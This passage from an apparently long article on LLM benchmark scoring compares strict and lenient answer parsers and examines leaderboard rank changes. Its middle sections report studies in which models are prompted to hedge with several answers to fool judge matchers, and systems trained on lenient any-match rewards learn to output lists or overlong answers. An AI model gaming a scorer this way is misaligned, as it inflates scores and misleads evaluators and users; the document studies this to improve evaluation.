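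The main experiment, with 26,665 responses, separates these failures more cleanly from responses with several answers. A judge first picked out responses that gave the gold answer, the earlier wrong answer or another wrong answer. A fixed rule then divided the rest into 283 technical failures, 4,509 statements that the model couldn't answer, and 256 responses with "no single answer". The last group includes several answers, hedged answers that the judge wouldn't credit, and responses with no answer line. This whole group made up only 1.0% of all responses, and at most 3.8% for any model under any type of evidence.

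### How to split a gap between two scores

These studies suggest a procedure for finding out why a strict and a lenient scorer disagree.

1. Keep the full text of every response and record why the model stopped. Set aside responses that are empty or that end at the length limit before giving an answer.
2. Turn off the fallback. For each remaining response, record whether the strict parser finds no candidate, one candidate or several different ones.
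3. Read the responses in which it finds none. Label each as one answer in another form, several answers, or no answer.
4. Read the responses in which it finds several, and record whether the model settles on one.
5. Read a random sample of the responses in which it finds one, including some that the scorer marked right.
6. Compare every single or settled answer with the gold answer.
7. For each group, count how many responses each scorer credits. The differences add up to the gap.

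The readers can be people or a judge whose labels have been checked against people's. They shouldn't see the gold answer, the model's name or the scorers' verdicts until they have labelled the response.

Recording why a model stopped can help distinguish unfinished responses from wrong answers. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) gave each of three Qwen models 150 mathematics problems, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per response. Their scorer failed 77 of the 450 responses. Of these, 49 had hit the limit without a final answer, one had hit it after giving an answer, three had stopped normally without a readable answer, and 24 gave a complete answer that the scorer marked wrong. A longer limit can recover some unfinished responses. Two DeepSeek models had five unfinished responses at 2,048 tokens and none at 8,192. With the longer limit, three of the five were correct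 and two were wrong.

Yang and Hou's parser takes the last answer line or box, so their study has no category for several answers. The study still shows why people should also read responses that the scorer marked right. The rule-based scorer put the DeepSeek models 7.89 points behind the Qwen models. Three judges then reread selected responses that the scorer had failed, which put DeepSeek 6.89 points ahead.

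The judges read only 24 of Qwen's 77 failed responses and 70 of DeepSeek's 75. Most of the Qwen responses they didn't read were unfinished, and the other four could change Qwen's score by less than a point. A larger concern is that the judges never checked responses marked correct, so their review could raise a model's score but not lower it.

The counts need to be separate for each model, because a model's size does not reliably predict how well it follows the format. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a text-pattern parser failed on 94.1% of MMLU responses from the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM and 1.2% from the 9-billion version. But in the Llama 3 family, the parser failed more often on responses from the 3-billion model (21.8%) than on those from the 1-billion model (9.0%).

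An alternative to reading responses is to force every model to use the right format. *The Format Tax* (2026) tested this by restricting the text that models could generate. The share of valid responses rose from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy, counted regardless of format, fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Because the restriction produces new responses, this test can't explain a gap in the scores of the original ones.

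Researchers should also check whether unreadable responses count as wrong or are excluded from the total. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), a strict parser failed on 58.3% of one model's responses, yet the reported accuracy was 85.68%, which would be impossible if every failure counted as wrong. A looser parser cut the failures to 1.9% and raised accuracy to 90.17%. On one group of true claims, however, the looser parser lowered average accuracy from 79.05% to 71.50%, because many of the recovered answers were wrong.

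*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* counts completed responses without a readable option as wrong in its ordinary accuracy, but excludes them from the rates it reports for questions whose correct option has been removed. It also tracks these responses separately, so readers can distinguish them from responses with a readable option.

Researchers can keep the strict score even after they find out why it differs from a lenient one. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) keeps it as the benchmark result and uses a lenient score only to explain failures. This makes sense if the software that will use the model needs a fixed format.

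The table shows the procedure applied to 1,000 invented responses. The strict scorer requires a single boxed letter and fails any response with several candidates, while the lenient scorer uses the any-match rule. The last column counts responses whose single or settled answer is right.

| Group | Responses | Strict credits | Lenient credits | Right after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, requested form | 600 | 450 | 450 | 450 |
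| One answer, another form | 200 | 0 | 140 | 140 |
| Several candidates, one chosen | 100 | 0 | 85 | 60 |
| Several candidates, none chosen | 40 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| No answer, or cut off before one | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 450 | 700 | 650 |

The strict score is 45.0% and the any-match score is 70.0%. Of the 25-point gap, 14 points come from unreadable format and 11 from responses with several candidate answers. A better parser would raise the strict score to 59.0% with the reject rule still in place. Also exempting responses that settle on one answer from that rule would raise it to 65.0%. The remaining five points are credit that the any-match rule gives to responses that never settled on the right answer.

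## Tests of whether listing extra answers raises a score

The main argument for a reject rule is that, without one, a model could gain credit by listing answers instead of choosing one. Under an any-match rule, an extra candidate can raise the score but never lower it. Many free-text benchmarks use a judge, however, which might detect this tactic. Some experiments have tested whether lists fool judges, and others show whether training leads a system to produce lists without being asked.

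### Judges given deliberately hedged answers

In answer matching, a model answers a question without seeing answer options, and a judge (the matcher) compares the response with the gold answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that recent matchers agree with human graders about as well as the graders agree with each other. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, a matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 agreement with a rule-based checker, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

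Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, point out that this earlier work used responses with a single, unambiguous answer. They tested whether a model could fool a matcher with less definite responses. They removed questions that make no sense without answer options, which left 3,367 from MMLU-Pro and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B answered these questions under four prompts.

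- The baseline prompt asked for a concise answer of three or four sentences.
- The "strategic" prompt suggested including several answers when the model was unsure.
- The "forward" prompt supplied the options and asked the model to present the most correct and the most incorrect one as equally valid, with the correct one first.
- The "verbose" prompt asked for 10 to 15 sentences.

The same two models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B, scored the responses as four matchers. Each model gave a binary verdict (match or no match) in one matcher and a graded score from 0 to 1 in the other. The instructions called for strict grading but had no rule about responses with several answers, so any tendency to mark down lists came from how the matchers interpreted the instructions.

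Extra answers mostly lowered the score. Khatore and colleagues report that every manipulation scored below the baseline, except when Gemma was the matcher on GPQA. The table gives the effect of the strategic prompt on GPQA as Cohen's *d*, the difference in mean score divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Positive values mean the strategic responses scored higher. Each cell shows the binary result, then the graded one.

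| Matcher | GPT-4.1 mini, qualitative | GPT-4.1 mini, quantitative | Qwen2.5-7B, qualitative | Qwen2.5-7B, quantitative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.09 / −0.24 | −0.54 / −0.79 | −0.24 / 0.22 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | −0.13 / −0.04 | −0.58 / −0.48 | −0.11 / 0.06 | −0.21 / 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.12 / −0.07 | −0.66 / −0.48 | −0.08 / 0.14 | −0.10 / 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.24 / −0.14 | −0.34 / −0.60 | 0.30 / 0.07 | 0.13 / −0.13 |

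On GPQA, the strategic prompt clearly hurt GPT-4.1 mini on quantitative questions and otherwise made little measurable difference. With about 100 questions per group, an effect needs to be about 0.28 in either direction to be statistically significant if the two sets of responses are treated as independent. Only nine of the 32 effects are that large. Eight are losses for GPT-4.1 mini on quantitative questions, and the ninth is a gain for Qwen2.5-7B with Gemma as the matcher. Under graded scoring, seven of Qwen2.5-7B's eight effects are positive, though all are small.

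The gains measured with Gemma as the matcher reflect its leniency more than the effect of listing extra answers. Its binary result for GPT-4.1 mini on qualitative questions is consistent with accepting 103 of the 106 baseline responses and all 106 strategic ones. A matcher that accepts almost every response can't test whether listing extra answers raises a score.

Khatore and colleagues also count how often the manipulated response scored higher than the baseline response to the same question. With the strategic prompt on GPQA, this happened for 0% to 9.4% of questions under binary scoring and 13% to 49% under graded scoring. The graded figure includes rises of a tenth of a mark but not falls. When GPT-4.1 mini graded Qwen2.5-7B's quantitative answers, 48.9% of the scores rose, but the average hardly changed because other scores fell.

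The strategic prompt is an imperfect test of listing, because it also told the model to be vague and allowed it to be inaccurate. In the printed example, the question is how a lithium ion's spectrum compares with hydrogen's. The baseline response gives the wavelengths as one-ninth as long. The strategic response describes them as shorter, "often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number", and includes no second candidate answer. Replacing exact answers with vague ones may be why GPT-4.1 mini's score fell most on quantitative questions.

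The forward prompt is closer to "B or C" because it requires two incompatible answers. It also showed the model the options, which should have made the gold answer easier to include. The responses still scored below the baseline, which is better evidence that matchers mark down contradictions. A more direct test would add a second candidate to an existing response, leave the rest unchanged, and compare the verdicts separately for questions the model originally answered correctly and incorrectly.

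### A selector that learned to prefer lists

A system can also learn to exploit a lenient scorer without being told to. *Don't Pick a Winner* describes a system that answers questions using both retrieved facts and the language model's own knowledge. The researchers had removed or falsified some of the facts. For each question, a small trained classifier called the selector estimates the chance that each candidate answer is right, then returns the best one or abstains. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so an abstention counts as zero.

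The researchers first used an any-match rule both to score answers and to label the selector's training examples. The selector learned to favor long candidates that named several entities. Under a stricter rule, the system's score with a Qwen model fell from 48.9 to 19.2, while the baselines' scores changed by only a few points. The any-match rule had accepted 435 answers longer than six words from the system, compared with 32 from the plain reader, a baseline that answers in one step.

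The score subtracts wrong answers, so an answer that changes from correct to wrong lowers it twice, once for the lost credit and once for the penalty. If none of the affected answers became abstentions, the 29.7-point fall means that about 15% of the answers changed from correct to wrong. The fall was large enough to change the conclusion, since the best baseline scored 29.4 under the rules the researchers finally adopted.

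To fix the problem, the researchers now send any answer that has more than four words or contains a list separator to an extractor. The extractor is a language model that is given the question and the response but not the gold answer. It returns the short answer that the response commits to, and a script compares that strictly with the gold name. They apply the same procedure to every method. They also relabelled the selector's training data with the strict rule.

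The final system scored 45.3, but it also had different training questions and different kinds of candidates, so the recovery in score doesn't show how much the repair helped. A later experiment tested some of the changes separately. Going back to lenient training labels didn't lower the score with Qwen and lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama-3.1-8B, so lenient labels did little harm once the selector no longer had lists to choose from. Leaving long candidates unshortened lowered the score by 0.4 points with Qwen and 4.1 with Llama.

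*Don't Pick a Winner* concludes that the rule for training labels must be at least as strict as the rule for evaluation. The failed version met that condition because it used the same lenient rule for both. Comparing the length of answers across methods, which the paper also recommends, would have exposed the problem.

The repaired scorer may still accept some lists. It allows an answer to be up to three words longer than the gold name it contains. If the gold answer is "Paris", the response "Paris or Lyon" is only two words longer, so it skips the extractor and earns full credit unless "or" counts as a list separator.

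### Recall as a measure and as a target

Researchers adopted lenient matching because older measures marked correct answers wrong once chat models began to reply in full sentences. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) compared several measures with human judgement on 1,200 responses from four models. Annotators accepted 961 of the responses and rejected 239. Exact match credited only 22% of the accepted responses, though it credited just one of the rejected ones. Recall, the share of the gold answer's words that appear in the response, averaged 0.85 for accepted responses and 0.23 for rejected ones.

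| Measure | Rank correlation with human judgement |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.27 |
| F1 (word overlap) | 0.47 |
| Any-match (the whole gold answer appears) | 0.53 |
| Recall | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.67 |

The choice of metric also reversed a comparison between models. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama-2 scored 0.6% by exact match, while FiD, a smaller model trained for the task, scored 46.6%. By recall, Llama-2 scored 59.3% and FiD scored 54.5%.

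Adding words to a response can never lower its recall. That mattered little in 2023, because nobody had trained these models to raise their recall. Most of the extra words were explanation, and a response that contained the gold answer usually gave it as the answer. The correlation of 0.60 applies to that mix of responses. A system optimised for recall produces a different mix, because adding candidates raises recall most where the system is uncertain. In those responses, the gold answer can appear without being given as the answer. The selector's tendency to pick lists is an example of this change.

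In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to answer questions with a search engine. When they used any-match as the reward, the models wrote long answers with extraneous content. Their main system uses F1 instead, because F1 falls when a response contains unnecessary words.

*ZeroSearch* (2025) reports the same problem and the same remedy. In preliminary experiments, its model wrote very long answers, which increased the chance of including the right one. The paper gives no figures for how often this happened. It calls the faulty reward exact match, but an answer with extra words can't match exactly, so the reward probably behaved more like any-match.

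F1 only partly removes the incentive to list extra answers. If the gold answer is "Paris", the response "Paris, Lyon" has an F1 of 2/3, because one of its two words is right. A model that gives Paris a 40% chance and Lyon 30% would average 0.40 by naming only Paris and 0.47 by naming both. Two one-word guesses have a higher expected F1 than one whenever the second is more than half as likely as the first. Joining the guesses with "or" instead of a comma adds a third word, which cuts the F1 to 1/2 and removes the advantage.

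*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) compared F1 and exact match as training rewards on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Early in training, answers averaged 2.85 in length with the F1 reward and 2.42 with exact match. The model trained on exact match later scored higher on both measures, which suggests that a strict reward can work better even when the final test is lenient. However, the difference in length is small and doesn't show how many answers contained a second candidate.

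A model can learn to write longer answers without listing several candidates. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) trained a question-answering model using only another model's verdicts as the reward. Its answers grew longer, but no more than 0.7% of them counted as hedged, and the share of correct answers rose from 37.0% to 52.1%. The verifier compared whole answers with each other, so a list did not automatically earn credit for containing the right one. Even an any-match reward doesn't always do harm. In the earlier audit of GSM8K scorers, the judge found the same number of correct answers before and after training with one.

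Systems have an incentive to list extra answers, but how far they exploit it depends on what they can produce. The selector could choose from ready-made lists. A model solving arithmetic problems has less to gain from naming alternatives, because it can't easily guess which few numbers are likely.

### Whether unresolved alternatives deserve a penalty

A list doesn't help someone who needs one answer, such as a date for a form, because it leaves them with the choice they wanted the model to make. A second answer can also mislead. *MARO* (2026) studied systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports. When the reports couldn't answer a question, one system mostly noted that the evidence was missing but then gave a nearby figure. *MARO* argues that a value from another year can mislead a policy reader as much as a confident wrong answer.

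Strict scoring gives a model that honestly reports two plausible answers the same zero as one that is confidently wrong, which discards information a user could act on. The final system in *Don't Pick a Winner* writes a response that gives both the answer supported by the retrieved facts and the model's own answer. When the retrieved fact was false, the gold name appeared in 63.6% of these responses with Qwen, compared with 3.4% of the plain reader's short answers. The share of questions on which the user got a wrong answer with no warning of a conflict fell from 69.2% to 11.1%.

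The warnings had a drawback, since the system also flagged a conflict on 12.7% of questions where the retrieved facts were right. The researchers didn't test whether people notice the warnings or use them well.

The wording of a hedge can also indicate how likely an answer is to be right. Qwen was right 79.9% of the time when it introduced its own belief with a phrase such as "I am confident", compared with 41.7% for "I believe" and 28.3% for "not sure". Scoring only the short answer ignores this difference, although Qwen used no such phrase in two-thirds of its answers.

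A reject rule is also suitable only when a question has one answer. The 2023 comparison of measures found that questions in Natural Questions often have more than one. Some ask for a list, such as the states in the north-eastern United States, but each gold answer names only one item. A reject rule would fail a model that correctly replies "Vermont and Maine".

If a question has only one answer and the prompt asks for one, marking "B or C" wrong tests whether the model can decide, which users care about. But that mark is a poor guide to how helpful the response would be to someone who can check both possibilities. It is also harder to defend when the prompt never asks for a single answer, as seems to be the case with SimpleQA.

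### Abstention, split credit and an instruction to commit

A benchmark can avoid treating honest doubt as an error by scoring abstentions separately from wrong answers. *Don't Pick a Winner* gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for an abstention, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above one half. Letting the system abstain raised its score from 39.4 to 45.3 with Qwen and from 30.3 to 35.0 with Llama.

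A scorer could count "B or C" as an abstention, as the SimpleQA Verified prompt does. This is partly fair, because a model that gives each option a 50% chance would average zero if it guessed, so it loses nothing by not choosing. But a model that has narrowed the answer to two options gets the same mark as one that can't rule out any.

This scheme can also reward abstaining too much. *Don't Pick a Winner* tested its system on ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained altered facts. With Llama, the system scored −29.1, while GenRead, a method that ignores the documents, scored −9.5 and abstained on 61.9% of questions. Every method had a negative total, so a model that never answered would have come first with zero. In *MARO*, a guard against hedging turned some hedges into clean refusals but also made the systems refuse some questions they could have answered.

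Split credit keeps more of the information because a list that includes the right answer earns more than a wrong answer. On average, such a list earns no more than a guess among the listed options. Candidates are hard to count in free text, though. A parser can count option letters, but it is unclear how many candidates a phrase such as "a factor related to the square of the atomic number" contains.

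A judge's graded score is not a substitute for dividing credit by the number of candidate answers. The matchers in Khatore and colleagues' study graded how well a response agreed with the gold answer, but their instructions did not include this division. A list could therefore earn more credit than it would if credit were divided, and the graded scores were easier to raise than the binary ones.

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to give only one answer. Rejecting responses with several answers is then fairer, because those responses break an instruction. The instruction may also make such responses less common, as Epoch AI's request for a single best guess reduced the number of unattempted answers. The drawback is that a model that follows the instruction will leave out a second possibility the user might otherwise have seen.

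The reader in *Don't Pick a Winner* writes a full answer that reports both sources, then names a single entity, or none, in a field marked "final". A benchmark can score only that field and apply a reject rule to it, so mentioning an alternative in the full answer neither gains nor loses credit, and the user still sees both possibilities.

A trained selector may choose better than the model itself. With Qwen, the "final" field scored 35.6, compared with 45.3 when the trained selector chose the answer or abstained. The format can also be too hard for a small model. On Mintaka, a set of more complex questions, Llama-3.1-8B often broke the format, and its "final" field scored −1.2, compared with 5.1 for the plain reader. With Qwen, the field scored 44.2 and the plain reader 11.3, but *Don't Pick a Winner* attributes that gain to notes of the model's own knowledge, which the system had collected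 beforehand and given only to the reader with separate fields.

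## Small models and the reliability of their leaderboards

People who want to run a model on a home computer have to choose among small ones, with up to about 13 billion parameters, and often start from a leaderboard. Scoring rules matter more on leaderboards of small models if these models name several answers more often than large ones do. Wang and colleagues found a high rate of contradictions in Qwen3.5-0.8B on prompts meant to provoke failures, which gives some reason to expect this. But even if a model often names several answers, a strict rule changes its rank only if it loses more points than the models just above or below it.

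### How many options small models name

Huang, Lin and Lin (2026), in *TCMQA*, tested 29 models with 0.27 to 14.8 billion parameters on 38,279 licensing-exam questions in traditional Chinese medicine. Each question has five options, with one correct option in 35,893 questions and two or more in the other 2,386. The scoring script collects every option letter in a reply of up to 16 tokens, drops duplicates, and marks the reply correct only if the remaining letters match the answer key exactly.

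On a question with one right option, this works as a reject rule, because a second letter makes the reply wrong even if it corrects the first. If the script takes every capital from A to E, as its description suggests, it would also count the "A" in "Answer: B", so it may fail some replies that contain only one answer.

Huang, Lin and Lin report how many options models named, but only for the 2,386 questions with several right options. The answer keys to those questions contain 3.50 options on average.

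| Model | Options named, on average | Exactly right, several correct options | Exactly right, one correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.84 | 44.3% | 77.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.82 | 18.1% | 41.0% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 3.61 | 12.1% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.40 | 55.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.25 | 50.3% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.84 | 4.9% | 53.8% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.90 | 0.0% | 20.2% |

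The two smallest models in the table named far too few options. Gemma-3-270M named an average of 0.90 options per reply, so at least one reply in ten named none. Of the options it named, 69.0% were correct, close to the 70% expected from picking at random when an average of 3.5 of the five options are correct.

Size doesn't fully explain the low counts. Qwen3.5-0.8B got 14.9% of these questions exactly right, three times the share of the 2-billion-parameter version, although it did much worse on questions with one right option (38.3% against 53.8%). The larger model's short lists may therefore be specific to that model.

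These averages don't measure how often small models give several answers to a question with one right option. The 2,386 questions each require several options, so a low count means only that a model left some out. A model that always gives a single letter would average 1 on both kinds of question, while one that hedges whenever it is unsure might average 1.84 on both. An average of 1.84 could also come from pairs of letters in most replies or from single letters with an occasional full set.

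Every reply with a second letter fails, so the share of such replies can't exceed the error rate, which is 20.5% for Qwen2.5-14B and 79.8% for Gemma-3-270M. These limits are too loose to compare the two models. Guessing one letter at random would score 20% on five-option questions, and Gemma-3-270M scored 20.2%. Frequent second letters would have pulled its score below 20% unless its other replies were better than guesses, so it probably gave one letter or none most of the time.

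Anyone could replace this inference with a count, because Huang, Lin and Lin released the output for every question. Their script also records the letter with the highest probability of being the model's first token. This method always gives exactly one letter, so comparing its results with the written replies would help find the questions on which a model lost credit for a second letter or an unreadable reply.

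*SATA-BENCH*, whose 1,604 questions all have at least two right options, seems to show a clearer effect of size. Its seven smaller models, with up to 14 billion parameters, chose on average 0.9 to 2.4 options too few, while the other 20 ranged from 1.2 too few to 0.2 too many. But this difference mixes the effect of size with the effect of how the researchers extracted the answers. More than 5% of the smaller models' replies were unreadable, so for these models the researchers ignored the text and counted every option whose first-token probability exceeded a threshold, which they set for each model on 100 sample questions.

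The number of options a model names also depends on the prompt. In a test with three models, *SATA-BENCH* found that stating the number of correct options in the prompt raised the average share of exactly correct answers from 33.0% to 54.0%.

Exact-set scoring can also penalize a model for giving only one answer. SecEval, one of the cybersecurity benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, has 2,189 questions, and 927 of them have more than one right option. The general instructions ask for "the correct answers", but the wording of some questions suggests that only one is wanted. Eight models gave a single letter on 10.1% to 33.0% of the 927 questions and got no credit for those responses, even when the letter was right.

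The three models with 8 billion parameters did this on 26.4%, 28.7% and 31.6% of the questions. Those rates are fairly high, but Gemma-4, with 31 billion parameters, had the highest rate, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 gave a single letter on 23.7%.

An extra letter in a model's response can also be correct if the answer key is incomplete. On a SecEval question about the risks of a certain kind of web request, the key lists two options, but most models chose all four. According to a model that Berriche and colleagues used to check the question against published security guidance, the key omits at least one valid option. Exact-set scoring marks every response that includes such an option as wrong.

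### A leaderboard that scored disobedient models more leniently

A scoring rule can distort a leaderboard even if small models rarely name several answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, describe a public leaderboard whose scoring rule did this for six weeks. The leaderboard ranks models on two multiple-choice tests, one drawn from 15 years of Taiwan's national examinations and the other about everyday life in Taiwan. By mid-October 2026, it had 215 scores, covering 107 models on the first test and 108 on the second.

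Models are prompted to put one option letter in a box, and the stated protocol marks a response wrong if it has no readable box. The board didn't follow that protocol until October 14, 2026. Before then, when a response had no box, the scorer looked for a letter at the start of the text, and if there was none, it took any option letter it could find. A model that never used the box was therefore scored more leniently on every question than one that always did.

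One model that used the box on 95% of exam questions ranked two places below a model that used it on 6% and six places below a model that used it on 32%.

The board now ranks models by the boxed answer alone and shows the pattern-matching score beside it. The correction changed 185 of the 215 scores, 122 of them by more than one point and 49 by more than ten, with a median change of −2.4 points. These counts don't show how many models changed places, because nearly every model has two scores and a score can change without affecting the ranking.

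Llama-3.1-TAIDE-LX-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model tuned for Taiwan, shows how large the difference can be. The first three columns of figures in the table come from Huang, Chen and colleagues. The last two are calculated from the first three, assuming that pattern matching gives boxed responses the same score as the box rule does.

| Test | Responses with a box | Score, box only | Score, pattern matching | Right among boxed responses | Right among the rest |
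|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National examinations | 32.2% | 16.5% | 47.9% | 51% | 46% |
| Everyday Taiwan | 67.0% | 38.8% | 55.4% | 58% | 50% |

The calculation depends on what the 16.5% is a share of. The figures make sense if it is a share of all the exam questions, of which the board uses a sample of 22,021. The caption to the table of exam scores describes it as covering only boxed responses, but that can hardly be right, because the model would then have scored well below the 25% expected from guessing when it used the box and about 63% when it didn't. The caption also attributes the model's last place in the table to its failure to use the box, but that failure wouldn't lower a score that ignored unboxed responses.

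Huang, Chen and colleagues don't report how many unboxed responses named more than one letter, so it is unknown how much of the 31-point exam gap comes from responses with several answers. The accuracy figures suggest that the share is small. If the pattern matcher had mostly been picking letters from restated options, accuracy among the unboxed responses should have been close to 25%. It was 46%, only a little below the 51% for boxed responses.

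If the model answered equally well with and without the box, and the matcher in effect picked at random whenever a response named several letters, accuracy of 46% would mean random picks in about a fifth of the unboxed responses. By this rough estimate, the correct picks would account for about three of the 31 points. The true figure could be lower if the model left out the box on harder questions, or higher if the matcher usually picked the right letter from a list. In either case, most of the gap seems to come from single answers in the wrong format.

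The choice of score also affects the ranking of models tuned for Taiwan, at least four of which have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Such models should do relatively well on everyday questions. When Huang, Chen and colleagues ranked every model on both tests by the box score, seven Taiwan-tuned models ranked an average of 6.9 places higher on the everyday test than on the examinations. With pattern matching, the average difference was 15.6 places. The comparison groups differ slightly, with 100 other models for the box score and 94 for pattern matching. The box score also provides little information about three of the seven, which used the box on under 7% of questions and scored near zero on both tests.

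Pattern matching doesn't always raise a score. On one civics subject, a single model scored 20.8% under a pattern-matching setup and 93.9% under the box setup. The model kept writing after its answer, and the matcher once extracted the letter W, which wasn't an option. Some of the matching failures may have involved a second candidate answer. But the scoring rule alone doesn't account for the 73-point gap. The pattern-matching setup sent only the question, while the box setup also told the model how to answer, so the two scores come from different responses.

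Large models also have trouble with the answer format. Two 3-billion-parameter models used the box on 98.5% and 96.7% of exam questions, more often than Nemotron-Super-120B (89.2%) or Llama-3.3-70B (94.0%). An early version of the prompt illustrated the format with a Chinese ordinal character, and the 675-billion-parameter Mistral-Large copied it, answering with ordinals instead of the letters A to D. It scored 58.2% and came last in the group then being tested. Converting its ordinals to letters gave an expected score of 83.4%, and with a corrected prompt it scored 83.9% and came first. In one subject, 827 of its 828 unreadable responses were real answers in the wrong alphabet, so almost none were unreadable because they gave several answers.

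This study's best evidence of a model failing to settle on an answer also comes from a model outside the small class. On questions about accounting and audit law, 15.9% of Qwen3.8-27B's responses had no readable answer with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and 14.0% still had none at twice that limit. Huang, Chen and colleagues found that only 8% of the responses that hit the limit were stuck in repetitive loops. More often, the model went back and forth between readings of a statute. A lenient matcher could pick out a letter from such a response and credit it as the answer, even though the model never settled on one.

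### Rank changes with more than one cause

Free-text questions make it harder to tell why a model moved up or down. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) introduces IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. Pall scores the same responses from twelve models by string matching and by a judge, the 3.8-billion-parameter model phi4-mini. The judge reviewed 344 questions. The other 62 are yes-or-no questions and kept their string-matching verdict in both sets of scores.

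The two methods ranked the twelve models very differently, with a rank correlation of −0.273. With so few models, the correlation isn't statistically significant. Its approximate 95% interval runs from −0.7 to 0.4, which is evidence against strong agreement between the methods but doesn't show that they rank models in opposite orders.

The table includes the three small models and three larger ones whose positions changed a lot. Positions are out of all twelve models, so some differ from Pall's ranks, which don't leave a gap after a tie. The last column comes from a later rerun of eleven models with a common output limit, scored by the same string matching.

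| Model | String matching | Judge | String matching, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 78.1% (7th) | 93.6% (4th) | 82.3% (5th of 11) |
| Mistral-7B | 75.9% (11th) | 91.4% (9th) | 77.8% (9th of 11) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78.8% (6th) | 87.2% (12th) | 78.8% (8th of 11) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7% (1st) | 89.7% (10th) | 86.0% (1st of 11) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% (10th) | 94.8% (1st) | not rerun |
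| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 75.1% (12th) | 92.4% (joint 7th) | 85.7% (2nd of 11) |

Two of the three small models ranked higher under the judge than under string matching, and the third fell to last place, so string matching didn't consistently disadvantage small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose the most.

Small gaps in score account for some of the movement. The seven lowest-scoring models under string matching were within 3.7 points (15 questions) of each other, and Pall found them largely statistically indistinguishable. All twelve models got the same verdict on 148 of the 406 questions, so those questions can't separate any pair.

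Some of the disagreement between string matching and the judge, phi4-mini, must come from the judge's unreliability. Pall ran the judge with three rounding tolerances and otherwise identical settings. Eleven of the twelve models scored lower with a tolerance of 1% than with an exact match, even though a looser tolerance should only let more answers through. Llama-3.3-70B fell by 5.7 points, while only 7.6 points separated the best and worst models at the 1% tolerance. Pall also read 174 responses on which phi4-mini and a second judge disagreed, and agreed with phi4-mini on 43.1% of them.

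The original output limits also varied, from 200 tokens for some models to 2,048 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, with no set limit for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the rerun, which gave every model 512 tokens, ten of the eleven scores moved by 4.2 points or less. DeepSeek-R1-Distill gained 10.6 points and went from last to second under the same scoring rule. The rerun also stored full responses where the original had cut them off, and it used different providers for some models. Pall couldn't determine which change was responsible. The jump is larger than the model's rise from string matching to the judge in the original run, so ranks on this benchmark can change even when the scoring rule doesn't.

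String matching here accepts an answer that passes any one of several tests. One compares the sets of words in the response and the gold answer and accepts a similarity of 0.72, so a response that adds a second, similarly worded candidate could pass. Another requires the two texts to contain the same set of numbers. A second numerical answer would fail that test, but so would any extra number in the working, and models were prompted to show their steps on numerical questions.

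No rank change on IndiaFinBench can be confidently attributed to responses with several answers, because Pall doesn't count such responses. In a sample of answers that string matching rejected but a judge accepted, the three common patterns were all ways of giving one answer in a different form: numbers in digits instead of words, explanations before the answer, and shortened answers.

Pall found that response length didn't predict which string-matching failures the judge would overturn, after controlling for question type and model. This counts against wordiness as an explanation for those failures, although longer responses have more room for extra candidates. It is weaker evidence about responses that give several answers, because these can be short, as in "B or C".

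Berriche and colleagues reran SecEval with a standard prompt, longer outputs and a judge, and the new ranking of ten models had almost no relation to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.03). Gemma-4 rose seven places as its score went from 9.5% to 78.3%. In the original run, it had given a single letter on 306 questions with several right options, which make up 14.0% of the benchmark. Full credit for all of them would have added 14 points, so at least 55 of the 69 points it gained came from other causes.

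The largest rescoring of a public leaderboard has a similar difficulty. The Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, ranked open models on six tests, including a mathematics test. In *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), Hugging Face announced that it had re-evaluated all 3,751 models ever submitted, because the scoring of the mathematics test was broken. The company used Math-Verify, a program that checks mathematical answers.

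In a discussion on the company's site, the leaderboard's staff gave one reason for the errors. SandInTheDunes, in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, asked why the instruction-tuned version of a 72-billion-parameter model had a very different mathematics score from the original, and quoted another user who had seen right answers counted as invalid. The staff replied that such models didn't follow the format of the worked examples in the prompt.

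Responses with several candidate answers may have contributed to other errors on the leaderboard, but replacing the checker wouldn't show how much, because a new checker can simultaneously change how the scorer finds an answer, reads the mathematics and compares the result with the key. The mathematics test was also only one of six, so if the overall rank came from a plain average, a model would have needed six extra points in mathematics to gain one point overall.

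Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard, which it says evaluated more than 11,000 models from 2023 onwards. The rescoring covered about a third as many, presumably because that total includes an earlier version of the leaderboard with different tests.

### Stable ranks and narrow gaps

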